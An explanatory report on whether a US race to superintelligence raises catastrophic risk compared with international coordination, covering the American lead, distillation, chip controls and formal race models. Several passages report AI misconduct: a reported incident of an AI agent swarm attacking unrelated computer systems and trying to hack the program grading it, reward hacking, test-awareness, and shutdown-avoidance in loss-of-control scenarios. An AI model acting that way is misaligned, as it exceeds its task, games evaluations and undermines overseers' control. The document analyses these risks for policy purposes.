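# Whether a US-led race to artificial superintelligence raises or lowers catastrophic risk compared with international coordination

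## The question, the terms and the choices open to states

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, including scientific research and military planning. No one has built it yet, but the companies closest to doing so are American, their nearest competitors are Chinese, and both governments treat the technology as a matter of national power. Some people in Washington and in the industry argue that the United States should reach ASI first, because a lead would give it time for safety work and keep the technology from an authoritarian rival. Others argue that racing is the main danger and that the two countries should agree to slow down. Both camps say they want to lower the chance of catastrophe, so they disagree largely about matters of fact: how much a lead would improve safety, how much rushing would reduce it, what governments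 do when they are afraid, and whether an agreement would hold.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a step below artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use the term AGI for systems that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. ASI would be far more capable, perhaps as far above people as people are above frogs. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that forecasts have shortened quickly since then, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

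The step from AGI to ASI could be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors that are then better at doing the next round of research. If each round takes less time than the last, the result is an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do. The case for or against racing depends heavily on how fast this process is. If improvement is slow, a country six months behind stays roughly six months behind, and governments have time to react. In an explosion, a six-month lead could mean that one country has ASI while another does not.

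Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. Chips are physical objects, a large share of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan, and a government can restrict their export or count them in a data center. This makes compute a natural place to start for a state that wants to hold back a rival or check on a partner.

A country's lead is how many months its best models are ahead of its rival's. A lead may amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority for one actor to dominate all others. Some analysts fear, for example, that ASI could find an enemy's missile submarines and so neutralize its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that a defender would have countermeasures that even an ASI would struggle to beat.

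Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. It is difficult partly because developers train systems by rewarding behavior that looks right, and a capable system often finds some other way to collect the reward. Many different aims can also produce the same good behavior in training, so developers who see the behavior still do not know the aim. Frontier systems can now frequently tell a test from real use. Loss of control is the outcome in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and humans can no longer stop or correct them.

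American official papers since 29 September 2026 use "Super Intelligence" for something far broader than ASI. On that date President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers whatever federal law already counts as AI. That is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by humans, which would probably include a spam filter.

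### The kinds of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of human extinction, lasting loss of human control, great-power war or permanent tyranny. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung trace these outcomes to three dangers of a race: being overtaken by the rival, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. They oppose racing, arguing that the United States risks provoking a contest that China has not clearly joined, and that it should work on AI safety both alone and with others. People who reject that conclusion can still accept the list of dangers, and most of them worry about at least one.

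Advocates of racing most fear that a rival will overtake the United States. At most one country can build ASI first, and it may not be the United States. Coming second is bad for a state but is not in itself a catastrophe for humanity. It becomes one if the rival uses its superiority to impose a rule that nobody can later overthrow, or if the rival's ASI escapes its makers' control.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Military automation cuts the time for decisions in a crisis, and a government might even automate the launch of nuclear weapons. AI capability is also much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so two sides can each believe they would win. A state might also start a preventive war, attacking because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that still looks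 harmless, but they think the temptation would grow if one side's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Loss of control has no close precedent in earlier arms races. An ASI pursuing an unintended goal could consume resources that people need, even if it had no hostility toward them, and almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off. If this account is right, humans would have to catch the problem before the system became superintelligent. Researchers disagree about how likely such a system is. In the same 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

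A fourth danger, which Rendall and colleagues raise more briefly, is tyranny by the winner. Whoever controls superintelligence would have enormous power to coerce and manipulate others. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, as well as the more usual worry that a Chinese victory would lead to lasting totalitarian rule. Solving alignment would not remove this danger and may increase it, because a perfectly obedient ASI would also obey a would-be dictator.

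These outcomes are not equally bad, because humanity might recover from a great-power war but not from extinction. A policy may also lower one danger while raising another, so two people who agree on every estimate can still prefer different policies if one cares mainly about tyranny and the other mainly about loss of control.

### The range of choices

States have at least six options, so "race or coordinate" oversimplifies the choice. The options differ mainly in how much they require of the other side.

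In an unrestrained race, the United States develops AI as fast as it can to reach superintelligence first, and accepts that less safety work gets done as a result. A more careful version is to build a lead, for instance with controls on chip exports, and then slow down and use some of the months gained to work on alignment, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged in 2024. Neither strategy requires China's consent, but the second works only if China stays behind and does not attack.

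Pacing by the United States alone means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, whatever China does. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down, according to the Associated Press story *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Under this option, the slowdown starts well before anyone reaches the threshold of ASI, and the United States would probably lose part of its lead.

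Limited cooperation is meant to make the competition less dangerous without slowing it. Two governments can open a hotline for AI incidents, warn each other of failures or share safety techniques. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Gulf News reported in *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* that Washington and Beijing were discussing a communication channel for AI concerns before their presidents met in September 2026. Rendall and colleagues are particularly hopeful about shared safety research. No state gains when a rival loses control of its ASI, so such research might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail.

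In a verified joint slowdown, both countries limit how fast capabilities grow, and each can check that the other complies. Verification covers any means of checking compliance. A moratorium is an agreed halt to the development of superintelligence, perhaps with other uses of AI continuing. Hundreds of public figures called for such a ban in October 2025, and many more plans for international restriction have appeared since, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). Some writers would add an institution, either an international agency to regulate ASI or a single joint project with a monopoly on the most advanced research. The idea of a joint project goes back to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority.

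Any agreed limit on development creates the risk of a covert project, meaning secret AI development in breach of the agreement. Rendall and colleagues also mention that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let people build ASI on widely available hardware, which would make counting chips less and less effective at detecting violations.

States can also combine these courses. A government can keep a hotline open while racing, build a lead to bargain from, or slow down alone as an opening offer for a joint slowdown. An article about "racing" and another about "coordination" may therefore be describing the same policy at different dates.

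### How racing became American policy

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made an early official call for a race in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. In November 2024, the commissioners' first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. They proposed two measures to get there, neither of which dealt with safety: multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defense procurement, for the project's supplies.

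The Commission can only advise, but the next administration adopted the race as policy. Trump signed an order on American AI leadership within days of taking office in January 2025, and in July the White House published the plan that the order had called for, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its three signatories, including Marco Rubio, wrote that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win it.

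The plan includes safety work alongside its drive for speed. One section covers investment in interpretability and control, the research on what goes on inside AI systems and how to keep them in check, and another covers testing frontier models for national-security risks. The introduction describes the prize as the largest "AI ecosystem", which would bring the power to set world standards as well as economic and military benefits. This race is broader and vaguer than a race to superintelligence, and the two are easy to confuse.

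By September 2026 Trump was citing the race as the reason to reject a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters on 13 September, the day after Amodei's appeal. He accepted that the government could "put guardrails" on AI, but the Associated Press reported that he also said winning would itself help to address the risks. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised not to "stifle growth" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed the call, Gulf News reported.

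What governments say about racing can differ from what they do. The US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, even allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips into China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not raced consistently. They also doubt that Beijing is racing to ASI, at least publicly. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that no single country should dominate AI and urged international cooperation. But a government that is behind has its own reasons to say this, and the statement is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories are doing.

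### Why the evidence is indirect

Whether racing raises or lowers risk depends on a comparison between two futures, at most one of which will happen. Nobody has built ASI, so there is no record of past races to it or treaties against it. Even afterward, it would be hard to tell from the outcome which choice had been safer, because a race might end well by luck and an agreement might end badly even if it had been the less risky choice.

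The pace of AI development in China and the United States depends partly on how fast each country's leaders believe the other is moving. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one. If they are right, an estimate of how China would behave during an American sprint is a poor guide to how it would respond to an American offer to slow down.

A state can seek an agreement but cannot guarantee that it will hold. Suppose, for illustration, that racing carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, an agreement that holds carries 5 percent, and an agreement that breaks carries 30 percent, because the party that complied has lost its lead to the one that cheated. If h is the chance that the agreement holds, the risk of seeking one is 5h + 30(1 − h) percent, which is below 20 percent only when h is above 0.4. If a broken agreement instead puts both countries back in the race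 at the same 20 percent risk, seeking one lowers the risk whenever h is above zero. The two camps often argue about how dangerous racing is, but the chance that an agreement breaks and the risk if it does can matter just as much.

No one can measure these quantities directly, so researchers have to study the links one at a time, using mathematical models of races, the record of what companies and governments have done under competitive pressure, the history of arms control, war games and expert judgment. A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions fit the United States and China. The history of nuclear weapons is evidence of how states actually behaved, but nuclear weapons could not do the research for their successors, as AI systems might.

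## How large the American lead is and how much safety it could buy

The American lead is the easiest of these links to measure. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by roughly seven months, and people who want the United States to reach superintelligence first often say it could use a lead of that size to work on safety. Whether it could depends on how fast the lead would shrink once American companies slowed down, and on whether the people in charge would let it shrink.

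### What a lead is for

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected an intelligence explosion within a few years, during which developers would need to pause to check that each new generation of systems still did what they wanted. He argued that a country two years ahead of its rival could use some months of that lead for extra alignment work and still reach superintelligence first, but a country only two months ahead could not pause without risking its lead.

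Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead was the only realistic way to get a deal with China. If two rivals are level, each is strongly tempted to break a treaty, because a short secret sprint during an intelligence explosion could decide the race. Once China saw that it had lost, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reached a similar view of the lead, although he was arguing for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them.

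He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 they were worth studying, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a month of delay is much more useful now than it was in 2023, and it may be more useful still when models are closer to superintelligence. That is a reason to preserve a lead and use it to slow down later, although a government that waits for the best moment may miss it.

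Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as they are ahead, because if they slow by more, Chinese projects that have kept going will overtake them. He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible".

A lead can also keep a less careful developer from reaching superintelligence first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. He also fears an authoritarian victory, in which Chinese projects that avoided those risks could still dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. The claim about alignment depends on how much more careful the American companies are. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their best models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often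 keep theirs internal for months. But the incident that frightened Amodei involved an American company, and he says that similar, milder ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American developers may be more careful than Chinese ones and still not careful enough, in which case beating China would remove only part of the danger.

Amodei's plan for China also includes negotiation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release, and a still harder one would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The United States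 would keep its export controls in place during the talks, so China would be negotiating while behind. Whether this helps is less clear, because a country that is behind may be more eager for the leader to slow down, but it may also refuse to sign anything that would keep it in second place.

### How far behind China is

The most careful measurement of the American lead comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the lead as the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

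For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in November 2025 and scored about 145. OpenAI's o3, which scored about 147, had come out in April, a little under seven months earlier. The margin of error for Kimi's score runs from roughly 143 to 147. American models had been gaining about 1.5 points a month over the previous year or so, so that uncertainty alone could move the estimated American lead by more than a month in either direction.

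Those scores end in December 2025, and the gap has changed since then. Epoch AI found that from January to about May 2026, the best models with downloadable weights, most of which are Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. NDTV reported that a study by the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI comparison that placed the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese firms lose access to chips and to American models' outputs.

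All these figures are based on publicly available models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for models that American companies have not released. This is an informed guess, and the true figure may change considerably from quarter to quarter.

There is also more than one way to measure the gap, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Epoch's figure measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. A government deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The two figures match only if both sides keep progressing at the same steady speed. If American progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei says, and Chinese progress has not, China would need more than seven months to reach today's American frontier. The second figure is a forecast that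 depends on guesses about chips, talent and how much AI will speed up its own development.

### Chips, copying and theft

China is closer behind the US than its hardware alone would predict. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, based on the top American labs having about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the institute estimated that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that Chinese firms win back about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining gap is close to the one Epoch measured.

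A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Four times the chips is two doublings, or half of the 13 months, so this is the same estimate in different units. The conversion from compute to time is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years, while the institute's rule would make it about 11 months.

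The distillation half of the estimate is weaker than the compute half. The institute based it partly on experiments by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports an experiment of this kind, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. But a small model learning from the same company's larger one is an easier case than a top Chinese model catching up with a competitor's. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

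Some researchers think such estimates overstate how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models are a very good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of that progress. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only up to a point and that Chinese labs have made real innovations of their own. Both could be right about the innovations without changing the estimate much, because American labs read Chinese papers too. But if distillation is worth two months instead of six, China would keep progressing at nearly its present speed while America slowed down.

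Distillation is one form of fast-following, which means catching up more cheaply by learning from the leader's models, methods and data. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where one rider shelters behind another. A lab that is a few months behind can copy training methods that others have already tested. It can also buy specialized datasets for a fraction of the price frontier labs paid when the data was new. These advantages shrink as the follower catches up and end once no one is ahead. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming forbade the company's AI division to distill other companies' models, and one reported reason was that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

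American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, the Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. It adds that even when the reasoning is hidden, a customer can see the code a model writes and the steps it takes. A Chinese lab can run that code, check that it works and train on it. So the copying may be hardest to stop in programming, which is also the skill most useful for building the next AI.

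Export controls affect the other half of the estimate, compute. They restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and, since December 2024, the fast memory the chips need. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of these controls. It uses only 16 times as much because Chinese firms still get American chips. They buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the limits, and smuggle others, but they rent most of them. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and take it home.

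In November 2026 Washington moved against renting, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases because it lacks chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Beijing could respond to tighter controls by restricting the rare earths used in American missiles and drones. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad, even though he said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted.

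Theft could end the lead much faster than distillation. A lab that distills learns from an existing model and ends up with a weaker version, while a thief who takes the model's weights, the numbers produced by its training, has the model itself at once. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) lists industrial espionage as one of China's three ways of making up for its shortage of chips, alongside distillation and getting more computing power. Aschenbrenner's worst case was a theft just as AI became able to do AI research by itself, because China could then use the stolen model to start its own intelligence explosion. China would still have fewer chips to run the model on, but a company that slows down for safety work while its best model is poorly guarded may lose its whole lead in a day.

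### What slowing down would cost

If China would carry on at full speed while the United States slowed, each month of American delay would use up a month of the lead. If China's progress depends partly on America's, the lead would last longer. Suppose that at full speed both countries advance equally fast, so the gap stays the same. The United States then runs at a fraction f of full speed for T months, and covers only fT months' worth of progress. If a share d of Chinese progress depends on American progress, that share slows by the same proportion, and China covers T(1 − d) + dfT. Subtracting the American figure from the Chinese one shows how much the lead shrinks:

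loss of lead = T(1 − f)(1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States works at half speed for a year, so that T is 12 and f is 0.5. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress at all, the lead shrinks by six months. If half of it does, the lead shrinks by three. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. In that case d equals 1, and the United States could slow down as much as it liked without losing any of its lead.

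The same formula gives the total delay a lead allows. Slowing down postpones American progress by T(1 − f) months. A lead of L months runs out when that delay reaches L/(1 − d) months, however sharply the country slows down. A seven-month lead therefore allows a delay of seven months if d is zero and 14 months if d is one half.

No one has measured d, and the Institute for Progress estimate is not enough to determine it. If distillation always closes half of the gap that would otherwise exist, then half of China's progress depends on America's, and d is 0.5. If distillation gives China a fixed boost of 6.5 months that Chinese labs would keep after an American slowdown, d is zero. The first seems closer to how copying works, since a lab has less to learn from a model that is only slightly better than its own. But Chinese labs that gain less from copying may put more effort into their own research,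 which would lower d over time.

With the institute's figures and d at 0.5, blocking distillation would not give the United States any more time in which to slow down. A lead of 6.5 months already allows 13 months of delay. If American companies stopped all distillation before slowing down, their lead would eventually grow to 13 months, but China would no longer depend on them, so they could still delay by only 13 months. Blocking distillation would leave China further behind in the meantime, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about what China would do with a strong model.

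ChinaTalk was fairly hopeful about two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits how much compute companies may use, or how much they may use AI in AI research. This would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each doubling of compute adds a similar gain in capability. By the institute's rule, American labs that gave up half their compute would still have eight times as much as Chinese labs, and would lose a little over three of the 13 months. In the second, companies keep building at full speed but test finished models for longer before releasing them. If drafting gains China six months and American companies wait six months longer to release, Chinese labs would get each new model to learn from six months later, and the real gap might even widen. But this would not slow AI progress inside American companies, so it would not reduce the danger that worries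 Amodei most.

Both the formula and the compute rule assume roughly steady progress, so the figures are most useful for the period before an intelligence explosion starts.

### What Amodei proposes and what Anthropic has done

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned his appeal into proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger new model to help build later ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that Amodei also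 asks Congress to pass three bills aimed at China, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, although Mowshowitz says AI companies are not giving these evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. It has also promised to try a 14-day waiting period and to delay one pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

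*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long these measures would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so automates all AI research. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to AI that automates AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
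|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide ranges. The row for 60 to 90 days also rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delay is longer for the later milestone, presumably because AI would be doing more of the research by then, so holding back each new model would slow progress more.

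In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic would continue the rest of its research during the six weeks, so most of the work that leads to stronger AI would not stop.

The United States could probably adopt the waiting period of 60 to 90 days and keep its lead. Even if China did not slow down at all, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be shorter than a seven-month lead. If half of China's progress depended on America's, the delay would shorten the lead by only about two months. These estimates support Amodei's claim that a moderate slowdown gives up relatively little, but they do not show that two months, or even five, would be enough for the safety work.

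### Whether anyone would spend it

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI who studies AI in China, doubts that the United States will ever feel far enough ahead. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would make the country more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how large the lead would have to be, none of them had a clear answer. The policies they favored implied that a larger lead was always better. One way to extend the lead is to advance American AI through recursive self-improvement, which the lead was supposed to give people time to control.

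Qian blames this largely on anxiety about China, which extends to whatever China seems to be good at. People cite its electricity supply and the return of talented researchers, for example, but Qian thinks neither matters much to whether the United States has room to slow down, because neither would change who is at the frontier during the slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and no amount of power makes up for missing chips. And of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

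Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects to the idea of one overall lead because a country can have the best model and still be behind in robots or drones. He adds that a higher test score does not by itself win a war. If he is right, a rival's small advantage on benchmarks would be less dangerous than Amodei suggests, but a seven-month American lead on benchmarks may also matter less than it appears.

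The record so far supports Qian. Sacks took a gap of six to nine months as proof that every month counts, while ChinaTalk took much the same gap as proof that the United States has room to slow down. Measuring the gap more precisely would not settle their disagreement, but deciding in advance how much of the lead to use, and for what, might help. Perhaps the most important difference between Amodei's two essays is that the one with the waiting period gives such a figure, while the September essay, with its lead "as large as possible", did not.

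Several American companies also share the country's lead. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 in December. The margins of error overlap, and at the rate the index was rising, the four-point spread equaled less than three months of progress. A company that slowed down alone for half a year would therefore fall behind its American competitors well before China caught up, and the country as a whole would hardly slow.

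So the United States can use its lead for safety only if all its leading companies slow down together. Amodei's second step is meant to achieve this through common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress across the industry, but he admits that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to let in evaluators, and that he saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Unlike letting in evaluators, however, a real limit on speed might make a company lose its place in the race.

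### Whether months are enough

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Amodei writes that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small", and Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown could probably achieve this. Lifland and his colleagues believe reducing the risks that far would take many years, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research.

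The formula implies that a seven-month lead would allow a one-year delay only if about 42 percent of China's progress depended on America's. The share would have to be about 71 percent for a two-year delay and about 88 percent for a five-year delay. Almost no one who has studied Chinese AI thinks its dependence on American work is as high as 88 percent. The estimate that distillation closes half the gap would put the lead near the bottom of the range Amodei asked for, and only if the United States used all of it.

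Neither side has strong evidence for its view of how long alignment will take. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if it could not. Lifland's estimate of "many years" is also a judgment. If alignment turns out to need only months, a long slowdown would have delayed cures and other benefits, but if it needs many years and the United States has counted on seven months, the extra safety work would end before the problem was solved.

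Lifland and his colleagues would not give up the lead either. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, they would have American companies restart, as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government worked to hold China back. Under this plan, the seven-month lead would give the United States time to negotiate, and the agreement would have to provide most of the time for alignment.

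## Why a close race lowers safety effort in formal models

A country with a seven-month lead can use it for safety work, but it will hesitate if its rival might respond by cutting corners and overtaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine when that fear is justified. In a short 2013 model that is still the usual starting point, the size of the lead and the hostility between the rivals together determine how much effort the leader can put into safety.

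### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level matters, because its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

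A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent tyranny.

Now take two countries that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. A safe win is worth 1, so the most the follower can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Cutting corners therefore pays when

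s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a broader model and add the follower's safety level, (1 − e)Δ/e. This is exactly Δ less than the leader's, so the leader would lose the race if it added any more precautions.

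With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Raising enmity to 1 increases the risk to 70 percent. At enmity 0.3 or below there is no risk, because the follower would rather lose to a safe leader than win by taking so few precautions.

The follower makes the race more dangerous even though it never wins. In the example with enmity of 0.6, the leader expects a payoff of 0.5 and the follower 0.2. If the follower could bind itself not to compete, the leader would choose total safety, and the payoffs would double to 1 and 0.4. Both countries would gain from such an agreement, but a promise alone would not be enough. Once the leader had chosen total safety, the follower could break its promise, win with safety just under 0.7 and expect more than 0.4.

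Safety in this formula rises with the lead, Δ, and falls with enmity, e, so people who want a bigger American lead and people who want better relations with China can both cite it. But one policy can change both variables, and a wider lead improves safety only if it grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. At enmity 0.6, widening the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the risk from 50 to 33 percent. If the measures that widen the lead, such as tighter chip controls, also raise enmity to 0.8, the risk stays at 50 percent.

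The formula measures the lead in units of the advantage a country would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them would save 24 months, a seven-month lead equals about 0.29 units, and at enmity 1 the risk is 71 percent. If it would save only seven months, the same lead equals 1 unit and the leader can be completely safe. So Amodei and Lifland's disagreement about how long alignment will take is also a disagreement about how large the American lead is in these units.

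### More competitors

Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous, because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The average gap between the top two of n teams is then μ/(n + 1), or μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five.

More teams also raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of n identical teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts corners suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so it has less reason to be careful when it has more rivals. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

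The table applies their formulas to a race with enmity of 1 and μ of 2, which means the range of capabilities is twice the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

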